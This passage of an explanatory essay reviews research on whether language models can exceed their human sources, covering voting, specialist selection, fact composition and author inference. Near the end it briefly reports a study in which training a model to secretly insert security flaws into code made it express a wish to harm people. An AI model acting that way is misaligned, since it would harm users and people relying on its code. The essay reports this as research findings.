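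Access to sources also helped. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that could search the web, and the larger ones more often gave answers that were both true and informative. By January 2025, the earlier pattern on TruthfulQA had largely reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) noted that the most capable models now often scored highest, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

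The multiple-choice test had serious flaws, so it is harder to say how much more truthful the models had become. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 per cent of the original questions right from patterns in the answers, without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers only two answers. An audit of that version, *judging by the cover*, found that surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it begins with a negation, still help to separate true answers from false ones.

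Post-training hasn't always helped either. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences lowered the tested models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by an average of 25 per cent. This result comes from the flawed format, so it is weak evidence.

This is all consistent with the theory of voting. A perfect predictor at a low temperature still gives whichever answer is most likely to follow the prompt. Filtering the training text better, adding web pages to the prompt and post-training all change which answer is most likely.

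### Does training itself favour the truth?

A vote depends only on how common each answer is, but a model might also learn some answers more easily than others. The rules of arithmetic are short and cover endless problems, while a model has to memorise random mistakes one at a time. If training favours the most compact description of the data, a model might assign more probability to true answers than their frequency alone would justify.

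Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and Krestnikov withdrew several of its original claims in a revised version. He trained models from scratch on text containing 5,000 maths problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem came from the same false rule.

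Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. As Krestnikov points out, that comparison rewards the model for the scatter of the errors. If half the probability belongs to the correct answer and the other half is spread evenly over twelve wrong ones, the correct answer has 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct answer wins easily, although the model has done nothing except match frequencies. This is the chess vote again. To look for a preference beyond it, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error-making program could produce:

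share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure.

A model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent against random errors. Smaller models scored below 50, at least partly because they gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training text. The correct answer's share against a consistent false rule was between 44 and 49 per cent at every size, and about half of the shortfall disappeared when Krestnikov compared only answers of the same length. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, did similarly on problems they hadn't seen, scoring roughly 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and very close to 50 against a consistent rule.

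Changing the proportions made the contrast clearer. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct answer 36 per cent of the probability, although only 20 per cent of the solutions were correct. But when a consistent false rule produced 80 per cent of the solutions, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 90 per cent of pairs.

Models therefore show a modest preference for the truth over scattered errors, but compression may not be the reason. Krestnikov lengthened a false rule by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If models favoured compact rules, the correct answer's share should have risen as the false rule grew, but it was 56, 52, 53 and 51 per cent respectively. The revised paper keeps compression only as the motivation for the research. The correct answer's share did depend on whether the model could learn to predict which wrong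 answer would appear. When it could, the share fell to around 44 per cent, although the model still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular wrong answer used in the text.

Consistency doesn't explain every result. The shortest rule in that experiment was perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer scored 56 per cent against it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In most of the experiments, though, a consistent falsehood was at no disadvantage. The same was true of Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

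### Students that outperform their teachers

A model can also outperform a single teacher whose mistakes are far from random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger base model on those labels. Sutskever was one of the authors. To measure the result, they also trained the large model on correct labels and calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

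gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60, the student 75, and the large model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, while those closer in size to their teachers could recover more than 40 per cent. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. The researchers could raise the result on the language tasks to nearly 80 per cent, even with the weakest teachers, by adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confident predictions when they disagreed with the teacher's labels.

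Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has the relevant abilities from predicting text, and that its teacher's labels mainly elicit them rather than teach it the task. This weakens the result as an answer to the ceiling argument. GPT-4 surpassed the small model that labelled its data, but it had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the experiment doesn't show that it surpassed the writers.

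Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that a student can outperform its teacher without any such background. They study simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. The teacher has few units, so it can only approximate the truth even with perfect data. The student has many more units but is trained only on the teacher's answers. It can still end up closer to the truth than the teacher if training stops early enough, because it learns the main pattern faster than the teacher's peculiar errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate that with unlimited training the student would reproduce those errors too and lose its whole advantage.

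There is also a limit on how far ahead the student can get. Measure squared error on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Medvedev and colleagues prove that

student's error ≥ ¾ × (teacher's error)²

If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could in principle be as low as 0.0075. If the teacher is only slightly better than chance, with an error of 0.9, the student's error can't be lower than about 0.61. Oliveira and Paquette find that for some simple patterns, a student's error can be proportional to the square of its teacher's, assuming that an approximation they checked in simulations holds exactly. With mixtures of simple and complex patterns, the improvement can be smaller because each pattern has a different best time to stop training.

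Training on the games of many poor players avoids this limit. If their blunders are scattered and the best move is even slightly more common than any other, a model with enough of their games can find it almost every time by choosing the most common move. More labels from a single fixed teacher can't correct its mistakes, because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The limit applies to a broad class of learning methods, and Medvedev and colleagues include students whose fixed features come from earlier training. It doesn't cover a student whose top layer was also trained beforehand. Like GPT-4, such a student starts with knowledge that didn't come from its teacher.

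## Combining what different specialists know

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most people share the same false belief. But most people don't write about most subjects. If the few who understand a question are also the ones who write about it, the most common answer in the text will be right even when most people are wrong. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They also describe skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that no single writer knew all of.

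### Letting the right people answer

Zhang and colleagues' proof of the ceiling assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Without that assumption, the ideal predictor is a weighted average of the experts:

f(y | x) = g(1 | x) × f₁(y | x) + … + g(k | x) × fₖ(y | x)

Here g(i | x) is the probability that expert i is the writer, given question x. The weights change with the question and reflect who writes about what, so nobody has to specify who the experts are.

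For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

average over x of [rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

where rₓ(a) is expert a's expected score on question x. In words, whoever is better at a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer take a test that is half medicine and half law, and each scores 90 on their own subject and 30 on the other's. Each also wrote 80 per cent of a model's training text on their own subject and 20 per cent on the other's. The model, sampled at temperature 1, scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 in medicine, and the same in law.

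| | Medicine | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Lawyer | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Model | 78 | 78 | 78 |

The condition holds because (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) is 0.36 for medicine, and the two negative differences for law also multiply to 0.36. If both specialists wrote equally often about both subjects, the average would be zero and the model would score 60, consistent with the ceiling argument. If each wrote mostly about the other's subject, the model would score 42.

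Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. If the doctor instead scores 80 in law, the doctor's overall score rises to 85. The average in the formula is still positive, at 0.21, but the model scores only 83. It now gives too much weight to the lawyer's medical opinions and gains too little from the lawyer's slightly better knowledge of law.

Lowering the temperature also helps here. If the doctor always gives the same answer to the same medical question, that answer has at least 80 per cent of the probability, so a model at a temperature near zero always gives it. In the original example, the model would then score 90 in both subjects. Selection alone can't do better, because each answer still comes from one of the specialists. Selection can therefore meet the third standard, beating the best single author across all tasks, but it can only tie with the best author on each task.

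To test selection, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world from a graph of real facts, in which relations such as "place of death" connect people, places and other entities. They kept the graph's structure but used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give every entity a fictional name, so no model could have seen these facts before. The graph had about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters to serve as specialities, then simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. A program created the experts' errors by swapping an entity for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The simulated experts wrote paragraphs by picking an entity and stating facts about it.

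A setting called α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert writing about an entity included each fact with probability

p = α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy on that fact's cluster. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs at a time, with α between 0.8 and 1. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model got nearly every fact right, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of them. Accuracy rose consistently with α.

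Voting probably contributed to the result. Take a fact that one expert in a hundred knows, and suppose the other 99 are always wrong about its cluster. At α = 1 those 99 never mention it, so every sentence about it is true. At α = 0.8 each of them mentions it a fifth of the time, which produces about 20 false sentences for every true one. The true version can still be the most common, but only because the false versions differ from one another.

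How well selection works on real text depends on whether knowledgeable people do most of the writing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), which Abreu and colleagues cite as a forerunner, argues that they usually do, and that this is why a chatbot answers questions about fish much as a fish biologist would. Astrology is an exception, because believers write most of the text about it. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them as facts. Cunningham expects similar trouble with conspiracy theories and partisan politics. In these cases the product in Abreu and colleagues' condition is negative, and a model could do worse than the average person.

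Cunningham also points out that post-training on answers written by paid workers may lead the model to make less use of niche knowledge, because it shifts the weights towards those workers, who are generally not specialists.

### Joining facts that nobody held together

Suppose one expert writes that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another writes that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government of Galadron Abyss. Neither expert alone can answer the question "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Galadron Abyss, which the question doesn't name, the bridge.

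Abreu and colleagues used the same invented world, but this time each expert knew a single cluster and wrote nothing false. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the question format, they added up to 80,000 two-hop sentences, each combining two facts from the same speciality. The test questions combined facts from different specialities.

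The model recalled almost every fact. When its training included all 80,000 two-hop sentences, it answered 34 per cent of the questions across specialities. The simulated experts knew none of the answers, so even a model that was just good at guessing would formally transcend its sources. A better comparison is with shortcuts that don't require joining the facts, such as always naming the entity of the right type that appears most often with the second relation. These shortcuts scored 20 per cent.

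Abreu and colleagues' explanation is that training favours simple solutions. A model can fit the two-hop sentences by memorising every answer, which takes one entry per sentence. Alternatively, it can store the single facts and look things up twice, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed cost for the second step. Looking things up twice is simpler when

number of two-hop sentences > number of single facts + fixed cost

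This explains why accuracy rose as the researchers added two-hop sentences, but it predicts higher accuracy than they got. With 80,000 sentences and 54,500 facts, looking things up twice was the simpler solution unless its fixed overhead exceeded 25,500 entries. If the overhead was smaller than that and training always produced the simplest solution, the model would have answered nearly all the questions correctly. Real training seems to favor simpler solutions only weakly.

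Abreu and colleagues rewrote the single-fact paragraphs in several styles, from bare templates to flowery encyclopedia entries, which raised the score slightly, to 37 per cent. Rewording the two-hop sentences had no effect.

Chain of thought helped much more. The model got more than 60 per cent right when it could write the bridge before its answer. For example, when asked what award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis had received, it would first write the screenwriter's name and then the award.

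Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the middle step turns the problem back into selection. One expert's text says who the screenwriter is, and once the model has written that name, another expert's text says what award the person received. At each step, the model only has to continue as the relevant specialist would. Since it could recall nearly every fact when asked directly, it should arguably have scored well above 60 per cent, so something about the two-step format probably interfered with its recall.

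Either method lets the model answer some questions that all of its sources would get wrong, so it meets the second standard on those questions. It doesn't meet the fourth, because a person who read both experts' paragraphs could also combine the facts. Few people read widely enough to do that across many fields, so the skill could still be very useful.

### Why the unwritten step is hard

Other experiments suggest that a model often learns to combine facts only about the particular people or things whose facts were combined in its training text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) created biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text also combined facts about one group, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The other group appeared only in the biographies.

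In the most successful version, small GPT-2 models correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people in the first group, even though those people were not in their final round of practice questions. They scored 1 per cent for the second group, although they recalled 82 per cent of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations with specific people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. This might help explain Abreu and colleagues' better result, since the bridge in a question across specialities could have appeared in two-hop sentences within one of those specialities.

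The usual training method may be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested three existing designs on questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. None got more than 1.2 per cent right. They then built a network that runs the text through the same layers twice and passes its guess at the bridge from the first run to the second in the form it uses for input words, a little like writing down the middle step.

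When Zhang and Chen trained the new network to predict only the answers, two of its three versions got almost every question right. They then trained it to predict every token, as language models do, and one of those two versions failed completely. The other's accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average but fell as training continued, and the six runs ended between 14 and 86 per cent. The decline came from the second step, as the model could still recall both facts.

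Larger models have had similar trouble. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned pairs of invented facts but couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. They could combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch on general text could all give a person's birth year almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing when the question required one extra step. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 per cent, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

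*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) compared training on text that states single facts with training on worked examples that chain several facts together. On questions that used facts missing from the worked examples, models trained on a mixture of both did better than models trained on either alone.

These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, when the best commercial models can answer some four- or five-hop questions without writing anything first. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from predicting text, because the newer models have also had a lot of post-training and their developers don't disclose what text they trained them on.

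### Learning a rule with a missing line

In the two-hop experiments, the training text stated every fact the model needed. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a small transformer could work out something its training examples never stated.

The main experiment used a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight lines. Gray hid one line by ignoring the model's predictions, right or wrong, wherever that line's pattern occurred.

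Comparing the hidden pattern with similar ones gives the wrong answer. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which produces 1. The three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all produce 0. Gray proves that no vote among the known patterns can favour the right answer if closer patterns count for at least as much as more distant ones. Three patterns differ from 111 in one place, three differ in two places, and one differs in all three. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at those distances, the total vote for the right answer is

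−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

This can't be positive, because w₁ is at least as large as w₂.

A two-layer transformer nevertheless recovered the missing line in 47 of 60 long runs on six of the eight patterns, sometimes perfectly. In shorter runs covering all eight, it succeeded in only 8 of 80.

The model could learn the missing line because it predicted four steps in a row, using each step's output as input for the next. A wrong guess for the hidden pattern led to mistakes in later cells, where Gray did count errors, and training could use those to correct the guess. A separate calculation confirmed that two steps always contain enough information to work out the hidden cells, while one step never does.

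The control experiments used a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. A model that predicted only one step got 63.1 per cent of the hidden cells right, about the same as always guessing their most common value. A model that predicted several steps but rounded each output to 0 or 1 before the next step got 65.5 per cent right. Accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent when unrounded probabilities were passed to the next step, because later errors could then be traced back through the earlier steps more smoothly during training.

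Language models don't normally train this way. They make each prediction from the real text, so a wrong guess can't make later ones worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a transformer can learn than of what it does learn from predicting text.

Gray's second experiment did use ordinary next-token training. The model received five numbers that reflected two operations on binary numbers, such as AND followed by a shift to the left. It had to write out a calculation using those operations and name them. Gray tested each of the 49 possible pairs of operations on models trained only on the other 48. The models averaged 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best of three simpler learning methods. On four pairs Gray studied closely, the average fell from 53 to 21 per cent when the models learned to name the operations without writing the intermediate numbers.

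The models had seen both operations in other pairs, so this is closer to combining known skills than to discovering a rule. The training data contained enough information to do much better. A program that worked out each operation from the examples and then tried every pair scored more than 99 per cent on all seven pairs for which Gray lists its results.

Gray claims only that transformers aren't restricted to judging new cases by their similarity to old ones. The proof about similarity covers only the odd-number rule, the networks were tiny, and many runs failed. Gray also says the results don't show whether language models learn this way from ordinary text. The results also don't show a model surpassing its source, because the program that generated the rows of cells had the whole rule.

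### Cunningham's earlier account

Cunningham's essay set out much the same routes two years before Abreu and colleagues. Its terms noise, specialization and interpolation correspond closely to their voting, selection and generalization. Cunningham derives the three routes from a simple model in which people observe the answers to some questions, form beliefs about the rest and write some of this down for a computer to learn from.

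A made-up farm illustrates the algebra for interpolation. Two farmers know that a field yields 10 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation. One also knows that it yields 7 tonnes with irrigation alone, and the other that it yields 6 tonnes with fertiliser alone. Neither knows what it yields with no treatment. A computer that learns from both farmers can calculate that fertiliser adds 3 tonnes and irrigation adds 4, so the untreated field should yield 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 tonnes.

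This depends on the two effects adding up, as Cunningham's model assumes, and on the farmers writing only about what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if both farmers also recorded guesses about every other case, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each farmer on the cases that farmer had observed. Generalization, like selection, therefore depends on people writing only about what they know.

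Cunningham found little evidence of interpolation in real models. One possible example was translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, but Cunningham knew of no test that confirmed it. Cunningham also acknowledged having no "crisp question" that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

The essay also defines four standards for calling a model superhuman, which differ slightly from the four introduced earlier. Depending on the standard, the model's error must be no larger than that of the average person, the crowd's averaged answer, the best single person, or whoever is best at each question. Cunningham argues that a model can meet the first three by reducing noise and combining specialities. The last requires interpolation or one of two further mechanisms.

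A computer may start with different assumptions from people and notice a pattern they missed, such as a cycle in astronomical records. It could also draw on people's tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, and a computer that has learned their judgement could go beyond predicting what they write and search for text they would find persuasive.

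Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy includes neither mechanism. In their experiments, each fact the model needs is known to at least one simulated expert. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", where a model would learn to do something that none of its sources could do even in part.

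## How a prompt selects whose writing the model continues

A question about medicine leads a model mostly to writing by doctors, both good and bad, but plenty of patients write about medicine too. The rest of the prompt can narrow the choice. A question phrased as in a medical journal probably comes from a specialist, while the same question full of spelling mistakes probably doesn't. A model that didn't use this difference would predict the following text less accurately.

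### Predicting by guessing the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why training rewards this kind of guess. A large collection of text contains many contradictions, but most documents in it are coherent because one person with one set of beliefs wrote each of them. The opening of a document therefore helps to predict the rest. Andreas gives the example of a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it, a model has to infer what else someone with this rare belief would believe, rather than repeat what most people say about rutabagas.

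Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation and a a kind of author. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(y | a, x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of author. This is the same weighted average that described the doctor and the lawyer, except that x now includes everything in the prompt and not just the subject. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(a | x) = P(a) × P(x | a) / P(x)

Here P(a) is the share of the text that authors of kind a wrote, P(x | a) is how likely such an author is to write the prompt, and dividing by P(x) makes the weights add up to 1. If the training text came from such a mixture, any model that predicts it perfectly will give the same probabilities as the formula, even if the model doesn't contain a list of authors or carry out this calculation.

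*Simulators*, a widely read September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, takes this idea further. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the essay argues that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator. It continues texts according to their usual patterns, much as the laws of physics continue a physical process, and the people in the texts are only things it simulates. Early writers on AI safety had instead expected advanced AI to be an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. Janus tells of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. On Janus's account, the first answer was a continuation of a text containing the question, not an attempt to answer it.

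That single anecdote doesn't show how often such a prompt works. But if Janus is right, a poor answer is only weak evidence that a model couldn't have given a better one.

### How much a prompt can help

Suppose experts wrote 5 per cent of the text on a subject and are right 90 per cent of the time, while everyone else is right 40 per cent of the time. If the prompt gives no clue about the author, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 is right 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 40 = 42.5 per cent of the time.

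How much a prompt improves on that depends on how much more likely an expert is to write it than a non-expert. Before the prompt, the odds that the author is an expert are 1 to 19. If an expert is ten times as likely as a non-expert to write the prompt, the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or 34 per cent. The model is then right about 57 per cent of the time.

| The prompt's likelihood from an expert, compared with a non-expert | Chance that the author is an expert | Accuracy at temperature 1 |
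|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| The same | 5% | 42.5% |
| 10 times | 34% | 57.2% |
| 100 times | 84% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 89.1% |

No prompt can raise the model's accuracy above 90 per cent, because even a model that imitates only experts will reproduce their mistakes. A prompt that suggests an incompetent author lowers accuracy by only about two points, because the model was already imitating mostly non-experts. If experts had written most of the text, a bad prompt would lower accuracy much more and a good one would raise it less.

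A bare claim of expertise doesn't help much, because non-experts make it too. If experts mention their credentials in 60 per cent of their texts, and 20 per cent of other people's texts contain a similar claim, the claim is only three times as likely to appear in an expert's text, and it raises accuracy from 42.5 to 46.8 per cent. Something that non-experts can't easily write, such as a correct step in a difficult proof, would help more. Three independent clues that are each ten times as likely in an expert's text are together a thousand times as likely, though in practice clues overlap, because people who use a profession's jargon are also the ones who mention its job titles.

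The 90 per cent limit applies only at temperature 1. Suppose all the questions are alike and everyone who answers wrongly gives the same wrong answer. Without a helpful prompt, this answer has a probability of 57.5 per cent, so a model near temperature zero always gives it. A prompt that experts are five times as likely as other people to write raises the probability of the right answer to 50.4 per cent, and the model then always gives that answer. So a fairly weak clue can overturn a popular misconception. The model is also more accurate than the experts, but only because the low temperature removes their occasional slips, as it did for the chess players. This wouldn't work on questions where most experts share the mistake.

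These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that a pretrained model's prior over personas is unknown, so researchers can't directly compare its inferences with the exact Bayesian answer. They can still test whether a model infers anything about the author, and whether the inference affects what it writes.

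### Reading an author's beliefs and mood

Andreas tested both on an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of 10,000 articles was a list of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict the articles, then trained a simple classifier to read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier was right for 98 per cent of new articles. Starting the network from the average internal state for type A articles made it write type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

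When the network wrote articles without this interference, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with type B, and the remaining 36 per cent only with type O, close to the equal shares in the training data. The network wrote each article like one type of author rather than blending the three, and the average in the formula appeared only over many articles.

Sutskever co-wrote a similar study in 2017, which Andreas also discusses. The researchers trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. Using the value of one unit in the network, they could classify reviews as positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. They could also make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing this unit at a high or low value.

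Andreas also gave GPT-3 a short story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 continued it with Pat predicting that they would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, GPT-3 continued it with Pat predicting that the bowling ball would land first, and the narrator then saying that this was incorrect. The narrator of the second story therefore knows more physics than Pat does. Describing a character in a prompt affects what the character says, but it may give the model much less information about what the story's writer knows. This version of GPT-3 had already had some post-training, so it isn't a clean test of prediction.

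### A chess model's estimate of skill

Chess ratings measure a player's competence directly, unlike an author's opinions or moods. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from Lichess, the site that Zhang and colleagues also used. The models learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game and were never given the players' ratings.

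Karvonen then trained a classifier on each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game, to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. On positions between turns 25 and 35, the classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time for the larger model. The same method was right 69.3 per cent of the time for an untrained network with random parameters, so some of the information is easy to extract from the raw text, but training added a good deal. Players with similar ratings were harder to tell apart. Predictions of the rating itself were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

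To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a list of 512 numbers, called a skill vector, which Karvonen added to the activations while the model played:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the original activations, v is the skill vector, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α should make the model play like a weaker player. Each version played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, which is rated roughly 1300. Some games started normally, and others after 20 random moves. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

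| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller model, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger model, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller model, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drops in the last column are less informative than the gains, because almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, though Karvonen checked that more than 98 per cent of the moves were still legal. It is much harder to improve a model's play by accident, and on the random boards the larger model's score rose to 2.6 times its original value.

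Karvonen suggests that the random moves made the players look weak, so the model predicted weak moves. The classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The random moves act as a misleading prompt, and the skill vector partly corrects it. The explanation is probably incomplete, because random moves can also leave a player in a bad or unfamiliar position, and even with the skill vector the model scored far lower than in normal games.

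In normal games the larger model gained less than three points. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen says is above the model's own level, so there was little room for improvement. A real model can only approximate P(y | a, x), the writing of a given kind of author. Even after it identifies a strong player, it still has to predict that player's moves, and a prompt can't give it an ability it never learned.

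### Buggy code leads to more bugs

In programming, a file that already contains mistakes probably has a careless author. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested how such mistakes affected Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further to predict code from GitHub. The researchers gave Codex programming tasks, sometimes after examples of good code and sometimes after examples with subtle bugs. The bugs were ordinary, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character, and the buggy code often ran without errors but gave the wrong answer.

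Codex wrote more bugs after the buggy examples. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little, as one would expect if careless programmers ask for correct code as often as careful ones do. Codex also did worse with no examples than it did after good code. This matches the worked example, where a model without clues imitates the average author and does better with a good prompt.

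The gap between clean and buggy prompts grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy prompts. A larger model may have more ability that goes unused after a buggy prompt, and it may also be better at detecting that the author is careless.

A model might instead do badly because the buggy examples confuse it. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) is harder to reconcile with their interpretation. It tested four models on finishing partly written programs, and a potential bug in the existing part cut their success rates from 41–55 per cent to 0.5–3 per cent. The models often wrote the same completion as they had without the bug, which suggests that they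 overlooked it rather than imitated a careless author. But the completion had to work around the bug, so overlooking it was enough to fail. In the Codex test, the bugs were in separate examples, so overlooking them would not have hurt a model's performance.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same reasoning to post-training. They argue that it refines one character, the Assistant, among the many a base model can simulate, and that each training example is evidence about what this character is like. In experiments they describe, training a model to slip security flaws into code also made it express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the user's request in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same, but someone who writes insecure code on request needn't be malicious. Marks and colleagues are unsure how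 complete this account is. In a prompt, too, what a clue implies depends on its context, so a buggy example should do less harm if the text introduces it as a mistake to avoid.

### Labelling the training text

Users of an ordinary base model have to suggest a good author indirectly. The Codex researchers proposed the more direct method of labeling the training code by quality and then putting the high-quality label in the prompt.

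In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on text labelled as good or bad. An automatic scorer labelled each sentence or line, and the models learned to predict the labels along with the text. In one experiment, the scorer was a classifier for offensive language. When models trained without labels wrote freely, the classifier gave their text an average toxicity of 0.0141. Models trained with labels averaged 0.0011 when their text began with the label for good text. The method also reduced leaks of personal information and breaches of a style guide for Python code. Deleting the bad text from the training data was more effective only for the style guide. With labels, a model can still learn facts and grammar from offensive text without imitating it.

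It takes no special ability to avoid insults, however. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether labels could also make answers more accurate. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with the address of its website, and for the rest the documents had no address. The researchers then put different addresses before questions on common sense and school science. These are the percentages of correct answers:

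| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

Each test had about 1,000 questions, so differences of about one point could be due to chance, but the trivia site's gain of more than six points on CommonsenseQA is too large to be due to chance.

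Gao and colleagues found that the address of a made-up site, factquizmaster.com, also raised the score on common-sense questions by about six points. The model had no documents from the site, so it must have responded to the words in the address. When the prompt already included five solved examples, adding an address written to suit each of ten tests raised the average only from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. Five correct answers may already indicate a reliable source, which would leave little for the address to add. For a model trained without addresses, the average rose only from 55.7 to 55.8 per cent, though that model did write less offensive text after Wikipedia's address.

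Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Introspective X Training*. They had an existing language model grade documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and put one of five labels, from low to high, before each document. They then continued training a base model with 7.5 billion parameters on the labelled text. The model averaged 53.1 on tests that included maths, programming and general knowledge when the prompt contained the second-highest label, and 46.6 when it contained the lowest. A model trained on the same text without labels averaged 46.8. The gains were largest in maths and programming.

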